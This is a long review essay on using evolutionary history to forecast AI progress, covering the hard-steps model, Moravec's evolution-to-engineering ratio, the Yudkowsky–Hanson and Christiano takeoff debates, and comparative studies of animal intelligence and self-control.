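Most of this work assumes that the steps were hard and estimates their number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the number of steps and estimated how long each normally takes. Their fullest model has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence.

Before considering the dates, they assumed that each step's expected waiting time could be anything from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with the same probability for every tenfold range. They then updated this prior using the dates, allowing for the fact that we could only have evolved on a planet where all the steps happened in time.

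The probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence was 18 per cent before updating on the dates and 0.03 per cent after. The update also gave an 89 per cent probability that the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly one divided by the number of stars in the observable universe.

The dates mainly rule out steps with short expected waits. They fit an expected wait of a trillion years about as well as one of 10<sup>19</sup> years, so the most extreme results come from allowing such long waits in the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore asked what prior would reverse their conclusion. In a model with three steps, the prior would have to cap each step's expected wait at about 40 billion years before the model gave even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving. They think nobody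 knows enough about these transitions to justify such a low limit.

This is a reasonable point about the origin of life, which remains poorly understood, but the result combines that step with the evolution of intelligence. A tiny overall chance could come entirely from chemistry and early cells, which AI developers can ignore. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also say that the Self-Indication Assumption would greatly undermine their result.

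### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to think of a reason why evolution would have been late if it normally worked quickly. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can easily think of one, which is that the Earth was unsuitable for animals like us for most of its history.

Oxygen is their main example. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, based on the air at the highest permanent settlements. The atmosphere has reliably had that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need less, but they also had to wait, probably until at least 2.2 billion years ago. On this account, there may have been no hard steps, with each transition happening reasonably soon after conditions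 allowed it.

The usual evidence for hard steps is that certain transitions happened only once and at fairly regular intervals. Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and vary by 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Carter's model does not predict such regular spacing on a single planet. Hanson calculated that each gap should typically vary by at least three-quarters of its average, so these candidates are, if anything, too evenly spaced for the model.

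A transition that seems to have happened only once may still have been fairly likely. The first group to make it may have prevented others from doing so, or other groups may have made it and died out. Plants descend from cells that captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, did much the same thing with different bacteria around 100 million years ago. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

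Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. In their adjusted model, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. This made fast transitions more likely, but more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. They argue that anyone who thinks intelligence is common must explain why several different transitions each took so long, and that rare luck is the simplest explanation.

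Mills and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each transition, but some are much better supported than others. The oxygen needs of humans are fairly clear. But by some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Photosynthetic bacteria may not have been able to evolve until the oceans cooled below about 70°C, yet many climate models suggest that the early oceans were never that hot. The rise in oxygen could also have been a lucky event, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to Carter's model but have not refuted it.

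Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist who has worked on the hard-steps model, accepts that the basic version leaves out such delays. But he thinks the model can include them and still be useful, according to Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025). Both sides say the atmospheres of other planets could settle the question. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets. Watson expects astronomers to find only signs of simple life like that on the early Earth.

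Most of this dispute concerns transitions that happened before there were any brains. It matters for the milestones mainly because low oxygen may have caused some of the delay between the first nervous systems and the first land vertebrates. If so, improving the brain was easier than those dates suggest. Oxygen can explain much less about the later milestones, because it has stayed near its present level since before the first small mammals. The 220 million years from them to us must have some other cause.

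### Extinctions and dead ends

Carter's model assumes that a hard step, once taken, is never lost, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that had taken it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if this happened often, the planets where intelligence evolved would tend to be those where the remaining steps followed quickly, before the next disaster. More hard steps could then fit into the history of animals than the table suggests. But hard steps are also much more likely to be completed in a longer period without disasters, because the chance of completing *n* of them in time *t* grows as *t*<sup>n</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom think this greatly weakens the objection at plausible rates of disaster.

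A more serious problem is that the dates cannot show whether most planets get stuck with early nervous systems that can never develop into a human-level brain. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet with animals, but only one planet in a million gets a design that can develop that far. Intelligence then evolves at the usual speed on that planet and never evolves on the others, however long they remain habitable.

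This kind of luck makes success a million times less likely for early and late finishers alike, so it cancels out of the formula just as the rates do. It also does not add a hard step, because evolution makes only one attempt rather than retrying until it gets a better result. A history that depended on a one-in-a-million nervous system would therefore have the same dates as one in which any nervous system would have worked. AI developers could also settle on a design that cannot reach human level, but Shulman and Bostrom think people are better than evolution at switching approaches.

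## What the time gaps between milestones predict

The simplest way to forecast AI from the dates of the milestones is to assume that a long gap between two milestones means a difficult step for engineers and a short gap means an easy one. This works only if the later transitions were not hard steps, because we can infer almost nothing from the dates about how difficult hard steps were.

### Brooks and Moravec on old and new skills

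The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can sense a changing environment and move around in it well enough to survive and reproduce. He inferred this from the time gaps between evolutionary milestones. In his timeline, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, insects 450 million, reptiles 370 million, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. Humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago, agriculture 10,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Palaeontologists would now change some of these dates, but life clearly consisted of only simple creatures for most of its history. Brooks wanted AI researchers to start with simple robots that could sense and move around in a changing environment, and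 then add abilities one layer at a time.

Moravec had made a similar argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes at length. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to how old the skills are. The brain's sensory and motor regions contain the results of a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He believed abstract thought seemed difficult only because we are still bad at it.

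Brooks thought reasoning was easy for a creature that already had an animal's abilities. Moravec agreed that human reasoning relies on older, unconscious knowledge, but he also thought reasoning was not very difficult in itself. If Brooks is right and Moravec is wrong on that second point, we can use the short gap between apes and humans to estimate how much work remains for someone who has already built an ape-level machine, but not how hard reasoning is for someone who hasn't.

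*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without these, the only tasks left are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox. The essay also points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until machines suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012. Nobody could have predicted that date from the age of vision, which evolved hundreds of millions of years ago.

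Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, keeps the evolutionary explanation but thinks a skill's age alone is not enough to predict how hard it is for AI. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that being good at communication brings little advantage when the rest of your species is bad at it, so evolution selected only weakly for the skill until recently. On this view, a skill should be hard for AI if it is old and evolution has selected strongly for it the whole time.

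Erdil adds that strong selection leaves little variation between people, and that we tend to judge a skill as easy when almost everyone has it. He therefore suggests using the difference between typical and excellent performers as a rough sign of how soon AI will take over a task. On this basis, he expected mathematics, software engineering and much of scientific research to come before plumbing, car repair and surgery. This forecast covers the order of tasks but not the dates. To get dates from evolutionary gaps, we need to know how much engineering time corresponds to a given amount of evolutionary time.

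### Ten million times the original speed

Moravec proposed such a rate in 2000. He compared the largest nervous systems at various past times with the memory of common large computers since the 1940s, matching one neuron to one bit. The last column of the table shows each evolutionary gap divided by the corresponding gap between computers.

| Nervous system | Million years ago | Year when computers had as many bits | Ratio for the gap |
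|---|---|---|---|
| Worms (a few hundred neurons) | 570 | 1940 | – |
| First fish (100,000) | 470 | 1955 | 7 million |
| Amphibians (a few million) | 370 | 1965 | 10 million |
| Small mammals (several hundred million) | 220 | 1985 | 7.5 million |
| Early primates (several billion) | 60 | 1995 | 16 million |
| Early apes (20 billion) | 30 | 2000 | 6 million |
| Humans (100 billion) | 0 | 2005 (forecast) | 6 million |

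Moravec said that computers grew about as much each decade as nervous systems had grown every 100 million years. He concluded that we seemed to be "re-evolving mind (in a fashion) at ten million times the original speed". The ratio is closer to 9 million over the whole period, and it varies by no more than a factor of three from one gap to the next.

Matching a neuron to a bit is arbitrary, as Moravec acknowledged. If each neuron counted as a thousand bits, all the computer dates would be later, but the rate of growth would be much the same. The ratio therefore compares two growth rates and doesn't show that a computer with 100 billion bits is as capable as a person.

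He also compared robots with organisms by how they behaved, which gives a rough check on the ratio. He likened a light-seeking robot of about 1950 to a bacterium, the first computer-controlled robots of about 1970 to the first animals with nervous systems, and the corridor-mapping robots of the early 1990s to the smallest fish or average insects. Evolution took roughly 150 million years to get from the first nervous systems to insects, and robotics took 20 years to make the matching step, a ratio of about 7.5 million. But evolution took some 3 billion years to get from bacteria to nervous systems, and robotics again took 20, a ratio of 150 million. The comparison therefore supports the original ratio only for animals with brains, and it relies on one roboticist's impressions of which robots match which organisms.

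Moravec justified the comparison by assuming that evolutionary experiments occurred at a roughly steady rate even while brains grew exponentially. He thought a steady engineering effort could likewise support exponential growth in robot complexity.

Genes do not store the contents of a brain's memory, however. Erdil points out that the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The genome can specify only the brain's general structure, how it learns and some basic instincts. Between milestones, evolution therefore mostly changed the design of a learning system. The closest equivalent in AI is the time researchers take to find better designs and training methods, which growth in computer memory does not measure.

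### Converting the gaps into years

If we take the ratio at face value, dividing each gap by ten million gives the engineering time. Evolution took about 180 million years to get from the first insects to the first small mammals, so engineers should take about 18 years to cover the same gap.

Moravec based the spacing of his own forecasts on computing power, not on this method. He expected lizard-level robots by 2010, and in other writing from that period he placed the mouse, monkey and human levels at roughly ten-year intervals from then on. By his ratings in MIPS, each level needs 20 to 50 times as much computing power as the one before, and computers gain that much in about a decade if their power doubles every two years or so.

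The table compares the two methods using Moravec's ratings. The rating for the chimpanzee-like ancestor is based on his figure of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron.

| Gap | Evolutionary time (million years) | Engineering time at ten million to one | Increase in computing power | Engineering time if power doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect to small mammal | 180 | 18 years | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 20 to 27 years |
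| Small mammal to early primate | 160 | 16 years | 50 times | 11 years |
| Early primate to chimpanzee-like ancestor | 54 | 5 years | 4 times | 4 years |
| Chimpanzee-like ancestor to human | 6 | 7 months | 5 times | 5 years |

The methods roughly agree on the first three gaps but differ by a factor of about eight on the last, because dividing by ten million assumes that brains grew at a steady exponential rate. On Moravec's figures, the largest brains took an average of 67 million years to grow tenfold. They grew fivefold in the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees, which would have taken 47 million years at the average rate.

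The last gap may have been shorter still. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, our ancestors' brains changed little in size between 6 and 4 million years ago, and most of their growth came in the last 2.5 million years. If we count only that period, the ratio gives three months. If Moravec was right that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, it would take engineers less than four days by the same ratio.

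These figures are not reliable enough to plan around, but they show how much the prediction depends on the method. The gap between a chimpanzee-level machine and a human-level one would be several years if development follows computing power, or months if it follows evolutionary time. If the last step depended mainly on a better design, neither method measures the work involved.

### The short interval between apes and humans

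Shulman suggests that mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI may give little warning of human-level AI, partly because evolution had few hard steps. If the origin of life and the first many-celled organisms were among them, few are left for the period shortly before humans evolved. He notes that AI designers don't need to reinvent many-celled bodies because they already have computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a more detailed argument on the last gap alone. He made it in a 2008 debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic who lived before humans and expected progress to be gradual. Because chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our genes, the sceptic makes the badly wrong prediction that they will be 95 per cent as good as we are at exchanging ideas.

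Yudkowsky's explanation was a cascade, in which each improvement makes the next one easier or more valuable. He guessed that our ancestors first became better at predicting one another. This helped them understand themselves, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, where people who could outwit others had an advantage. Selection pressure need not have increased for this to look like a sudden jump. In his phrase, "we fell up the stairs". He admitted that fossils cannot show which change came first, and that it is hard to predict from a single case where a cascade will occur in AI.

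In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that humans differ from apes mostly in the design of their brains. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, were enough to make a human, evolution would have needed far less than 5 million years. Whether a gap between milestones counts as short therefore depends on what evolution had to do in it. A few million years is very short compared with the whole history of animals but rather long compared with the time needed to enlarge a brain.

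Yudkowsky also drew evidence from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a more efficient design had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking had brought little benefit, their brains should have shrunk. Instead, they grew about fourfold. He concluded that better designs made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that large gains in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. But he said this evidence could not show how much intelligence each extra gram had added.

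Hanson answered in 2008 that chimpanzees fell behind partly because species cannot exchange useful genes. Human inventions spread by imitation and communication, which limits how far the first group to invent something can get ahead. Improvements in AI might spread between developers in the same way. This is a good reply to the idea that one AI project would leave the others behind, but the projects together could still get from ape level to human level quickly.

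Hanson also used time gaps differently, in a 2008 blog post that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes. He listed four points at which growth became much faster: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million, farming 10,000 and industry 200. Each period was far shorter than the one before. He suggested that another transition might be due within a century and would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. This forecast doesn't require matching machines to particular animals, but it rests on just four events.

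Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating from growth curves without a theory of what produces them. For example, computer chips improved at a regular pace while human engineers designed them, but that pace should change if the engineers begin to think faster. The same objection applies to the ten-million ratio, because it reflects how fast human engineers worked in the second half of the twentieth century. If AI does more of the design work, as Moravec expected, later gaps should be shorter than the ratio predicts.

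### Whether evolution was selecting for intelligence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply to Yudkowsky in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge, so a few simple changes could plausibly have made them much better at all three. Evolution can also begin to favour a trait quite suddenly, when an animal's way of life changes. AI developers always want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expected AI's usefulness to improve more smoothly.

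Evolution also favours whatever helps an individual leave descendants. An inventor whose ideas benefit the whole group for centuries may have no more children than anyone else. Humans' takeover of the world was therefore a side effect of the traits evolution selected for, and side effects can change abruptly even when those traits change gradually.

The smooth progress Christiano predicted was still very fast. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also gave about a one-in-three chance that he was wrong and the change would be sudden.

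In a written discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had explained why AI might differ from evolution but had not shown that AI progress would be smooth. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years. If those genes turned an ape into something that could eventually build nuclear reactors, a small change to a design can produce a very large change in what it can do. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" but not 10 per cent of our impact on the world.

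Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim directly for general ability. He thought the systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3, already showed this by covering a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage, though with shallower understanding than a chimpanzee's. A machine can therefore be useful well before it has all of a chimpanzee's abilities. This weakens the chimpanzee comparison as a warning about usefulness, but deeper abilities could still improve suddenly later.

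The researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He asked why no other animal has anything like human culture, and gave rough probabilities to three explanations:

- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to animals with less general intelligence and weaker social skills than ours (40 per cent).
- They would be useful, but evolution does not select for them directly (45 per cent).
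- They are too complex for such animals to evolve (15 per cent).

Only the second clearly supports Christiano. It is plausible because language requires both a speaker and a listener, so one animal with a talent for it gains little. But Ngo noted that some animals have evolved altruism despite a similar obstacle, probably by helping close relatives first.

The first explanation would allow sudden progress even under steady selection. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then lasts an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) generations. If *p* rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the average doubles from 10 generations to 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. A small improvement in learning can therefore greatly increase the knowledge a species accumulates.

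Ngo also doubted that AI developers would always pursue the most valuable improvements. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If developers overlook an important idea while computing power keeps growing, finding it later could cause a larger jump than finding it earlier would have. Ngo considered Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. The argument depends on developers noticing what their systems lack, which is harder than wanting them to be useful.

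### Culture as the cause of the jump

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human jump did not come from a sudden improvement in individual brains. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die. Human culture preserves some of it. Pope estimates the effect as follows:

1. A brain makes at least two small learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation.
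2. Evolution updates the genes once per generation.
3. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to compare one update in a brain with one generation of natural selection. But the argument depends only on a large difference in speed between the two. Once our ancestors could pass on enough knowledge, progress would accelerate sharply even if their brains were improving at the same rate as before.

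Pope thinks AI has no comparable source of sudden progress. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model and then use what it has learned, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the results and keeping only a slight change to the design. He accepts that progress could accelerate quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or collecting their own training data, but he doesn't expect either to cause as large a relative jump as culture did.

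If Pope is right, the seven months in the table measure the wrong thing. Much of the difference between an ape and a modern human is accumulated knowledge, which AI developers can supply as text from the start. A model may therefore have human knowledge but still lack abilities that every monkey has.

But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Parrots can form words and chimpanzees have complex social lives, but neither has developed anything like a language, so some change in our ancestors' brains must have made culture possible. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that we cannot use the traits that distinguish humans today to work out what caused the jump. Chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but this doesn't mean that their ancestors had a latent harmlessness. Similarly, children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge might be a result of the cultural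 change rather than its cause.

Yudkowsky had raised a related problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, communicate better, and have different brains. If we attribute part of our success to one of these differences, we cannot also attribute that part to the others. We cannot tell from the dates alone how much each contributed, because all three changed in the same short interval.

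### Generations, populations and selection pressure

Moravec's ratio requires evolution to do roughly the same amount of work every million years. This is doubtful because small animals breed faster and usually have larger populations than big ones. The table compares two of the gaps under simple assumptions about our ancestors' generation times and populations.

| | Small mammal to early primate | Chimpanzee-like ancestor to human |
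|---|---|---|
| Years | 160 million | 6 million |
| Assumed generation time | 1 year | 20 years |
| Generations | 160 million | 300,000 |
| Assumed population | 10 million | 1 million |
| Animals in all generations | 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The earlier gap is 27 times as long as the later one in years, about 530 times as long in generations, and over 5,000 times as large in the number of animals that lived during it. If we measure evolution's work in years, engineers who need 16 years for the earlier step should need seven months for the later one. They should need 11 days if we measure it in generations, or about one day if we measure it by the number of animals.

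The best measure depends on how evolution made the change. If the change required rare mutations, the number of animals born matters most, because each birth is another chance for one to occur. If evolution mainly selected among existing variants, the number of generations and the strength of selection matter more. By either measure, the last step looks even easier than it does from the dates.

Stronger selection for intelligence would have the opposite effect, since evolution would have made more progress in each generation. Yudkowsky assumed in 2008 that natural selection had not sped up during human evolution, but by 2013 he thought selection pressures had probably been increasing. If so, the short gap makes the last step look easier than it was. Nobody has measured the increase, so we don't know whether it offsets the smaller number of generations.

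The growth of the human brain suggests that time is a poor measure of difficulty. The brain quadrupled in size over 2.5 million years, which averages about 0.001 per cent per generation if a generation is 20 years. Brain size already varies by 25 per cent or more among living people, so natural selection could have enlarged the brain much faster if the benefits had outweighed the extra energy use and difficult births. The time it took may mainly reflect when larger brains became a net advantage.

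The same problem affects the much longer gap between small mammals and primates. Moravec notes that brain sizes changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out, and that small primates arose soon afterwards. The fossil evidence for such a delay is disputed. But if most of the relevant change came after the extinction 66 million years ago, it took about 6 million years, and by the same ratio engineers would need seven months for the step instead of 16 years. The other 154 million years would reflect a lack of opportunity while the dinosaurs were alive, which would not delay AI developers.

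## Whether animals form a single ladder

Moravec's ratings put insects, lizards, mice, monkeys and humans on a single scale, and anyone who speaks of "mouse-level AI" assumes that such a scale exists. Comparative psychologists, who study how species differ in behaviour and mental ability, have argued for decades about whether it does. If "rodent level" names a single quantity, a machine can be above or below it. But rodents may instead have a collection of separate abilities that suit their way of life. A machine could then have some of these abilities and lack others, and there may be no fact about whether it has reached rodent level.

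### Branches and stages

The ladder goes back to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, or scale of nature. Psychologists kept using it long after Darwin. Marino (2024) quotes the psychologist Harry Harlow, who wrote in 1958 that animals' success on learning problems would roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale".

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the idea that animals form a single ladder in 1969. They pointed out that evolution produces a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch (Macphail, 1987, *The comparative psychology of intelligence*). A modern lizard is not an ancestor of a mouse, and its lineage has kept evolving since the two split. Arranging a goldfish, a turtle, a rat and a monkey in order therefore cannot show the stages by which the monkey's intelligence evolved.

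Their main target was the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who gave such a series of animals two kinds of learning problem. In one, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly swaps them. Rats got better at coping with the swaps, but goldfish seemed not to. Bitterman classed each species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike", and thought new ways of learning appeared higher up the scale. But his turtles were ratlike when the options differed in position and fishlike when they differed in appearance, so his own results did not give the turtle a single place on the scale. He later withdrew the conclusion that goldfish never improve.

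The same criticism applies to the milestones in AI forecasts, which combine the date of an extinct ancestor with the abilities and neuron counts of living animals.

Hodos and Campbell's point about history, however, does not rule out ranking living animals. We can rank them by weight, although none of them is another's ancestor. Macphail also described a case in which the ladder would be historically accurate. Suppose intelligence could evolve only by adding the same mechanisms in the same order, each depending on the ones before. Every lineage would then pass through the same stages, and a living animal from any branch could show what an earlier stage was like. Greenberg defended a broadly similar scale, modified to use levels of complexity. This version of the ladder can be tested, because if it is accurate, no animal should have a higher ability while lacking a lower one.

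### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1982, Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intellect between non-human species, in kind or in degree. He proposed treating the absence of any difference as the null hypothesis, to be kept until someone refutes it. He thought humans were more intelligent because they alone have a mechanism for acquiring language.

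His argument relies on what Bitterman called contextual variables. An animal may fail a test because it is not hungry enough, cannot see the stimuli well or lacks the hands the task requires. Rats that run for 256 food pellets slow down abruptly when the reward drops to 16, and become slower than rats that have always received 16. In 1967, goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish do not. But he later found that goldfish learn to associate a colour with the line pattern that appears on it, which is the kind of link he had thought they could not form. Rats also fail to show the effect in a runway when the experimenter switches them to a weaker sugar solution.

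A researcher can check for such causes by repeating a test under many conditions, such as several levels of hunger, but few have because it takes a long time. One species' success on a test also doesn't show whether an untested species would pass. Pigeons have passed versions of several tests that psychologists first used with chimpanzees, including one where the animal must stand on a box to reach a banana. Critics reply that the pigeons' versions differ from the originals in important ways.

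If Macphail was right, vertebrates have only two levels of general intellect, one for humans and one for all other vertebrates. Moravec estimated that a monkey's brain has 5,000 times the computing power of a guppy's. On Macphail's view, the extra power might give the monkey better senses, finer movement and specialised skills, but it has no demonstrated effect on general problem-solving.

Most published responses to Macphail's hypothesis were negative, according to *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, and later experiments have added evidence against it. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that research on birds shows real differences between species, and that some birds solve problems by more than learned association. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a task in which animals sort images into categories.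 In this task monkeys, unlike pigeons, learn faster when they can attend to one feature and ignore the rest.

*Macphail (1987) Revisited* is more sympathetic to the hypothesis and suggests that many supposed differences in kind may be differences in degree. It also concedes that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, since nobody can be sure that a test suits a species in every respect. For that reason the hypothesis is a poor description of animals, but it is still a good reason to distrust any ranking of species based on one test.

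### General ability in primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) reduced the problem by combining many tests of animals with similar bodies. They collected published results for 24 genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species) on nine kinds of task. In one, the animal sees several crossed strings and must work out which is tied to the food before pulling. In others, it has to remember where food is hidden, pick out the odd object, or move food around obstacles.

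Their statistical model treats a genus's performance on a test as the sum of three parts:

performance = general ability + special talent for that kind of problem + error

Primate genera differed little in which kinds of problem they were good at, whereas they would be expected to differ a lot if primates had separate abilities that evolved independently. No genus had a statistically significant talent for any kind of problem. A model that used only general ability correctly ordered 194 of 229 pairs of genera, or 85 per cent, where guessing would get about half. Great apes did better than every other group.

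The 85 per cent figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Deaner and colleagues tested the model on the same comparisons they had used to fit it. They also included only procedures in which at least some genera differed. Some samples were tiny, and in one memory test a single orangutan represented its genus. There were also exceptions, such as a learning test in which macaques beat all three genera of great apes.

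Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from different evidence. They counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much attention researchers had paid to each species. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and those with high overall scores also did well in laboratory learning tests. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, list this among a large majority of primate studies that found a general factor, and also list evidence of one in rodents, ravens, pigeons, cats and dogs. But a general factor within ravens or within dogs would show only that individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which does not put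 ravens and dogs on the same scale.

The primate evidence is good support for a common scale from lemurs to apes, but we can infer little from it about the rest of the ladder. Deaner and colleagues chose primates because most of them rely on vision and have dexterous hands, so the same tests suit nearly all of them. They also describe as flawed the idea of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence. They claim only that some primates do better than others across many kinds of problem.

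### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and many colleagues (2014) compared a wider range of animals. They gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species (23 primates, six other mammals and seven birds).

In the cylinder test, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. It then gets ten attempts with a transparent tube, and fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and bumps into the tube. In the A-not-B test, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move it to container B. Searching under A counts as a failure of self-control. Across all the species, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and brain size relative to body size had no significant effect.

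The sample that seemed to provide good evidence for a ladder based on brain size included no species from the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder test to three species from that genus in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. The table combines their results with some of MacLean's and adds two reptiles that Santacà, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tested for *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control*.

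| Animal | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct in the cylinder test |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Coyote | 85 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus monkey | 89 | 80% |
| Domestic dog | 87 | 79% |
| Grey wolf | 127 | 77% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 77% |
| Bearded dragon (a lizard) | – | 41% |
| Hermann's tortoise | – | 28% |

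Ravens scored as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large. Coyotes scored far better than wolves, a close relative with a larger brain. Among the ten bird species tested, species with larger brains still tended to score better. Santacà and colleagues also cite a reanalysis by Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain, predicts the scores better than brain volume does. The ravens' scores are less surprising by this measure, because their neurons are densely packed.

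*Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that guppies did as well on an adapted cylinder test as most of the mammals and birds in MacLean's study. Only monkeys and apes clearly beat them. The traditional ladder puts lizards above fish, and Moravec rates a lizard five times as high as a guppy, but guppies did better than lizards on this test.

The test has flaws that could account for some of these results. Animals that have encountered glass or clear plastic have an advantage, and Kabadayi and colleagues' birds had grown up with transparent objects. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved during their ten attempts, which suggests they were still learning what a transparent barrier was. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* attributes differences in performance to the size of the apparatus rather than the size of the brain. The best species score at or near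 100 per cent, so the test cannot show whether a chimpanzee has more self-control than a raven.

The A-not-B test produces a different ranking. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed MacLean's data and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. That would put birds well below apes, though the data included only a few bird species and one rodent. Each animal had one attempt. Kabadayi and colleagues object that searching a third container, which never held food, counted as a lapse of self-control, even though no animal had formed a habit of looking there.

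It is also unclear what the cylinder and A-not-B tests measure. Both *The comparative science of "self-control"* and Kabadayi and colleagues question whether MacLean tested self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Some studies find that animals' scores on detour tests such as the cylinder are unrelated to their scores on A-not-B. If so, "self-control" covers at least two abilities, and a species can be strong in one and weak in the other.

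### Elephants, bees and their senses

MacLean's A-not-B test of self-control requires an animal to watch a person's hands, but elephants depend more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight. They did badly on the test, which made their self-control look poor for an animal with such a large brain. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, designed a test that suited elephants better. Sixteen elephants learned to reach around an opaque box to get fruit, then faced a transparent box with holes in the front that let the smell out.

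The elephants did about equally well with both boxes. This could mean they resisted the urge to reach straight ahead, or that the clear box did not tempt them much. A second experiment, in which the researchers turned the box so that the opening faced a new way, was more informative. The elephants slowed down, which suggests they had a habit to overcome, and then improved quickly over the next few attempts.

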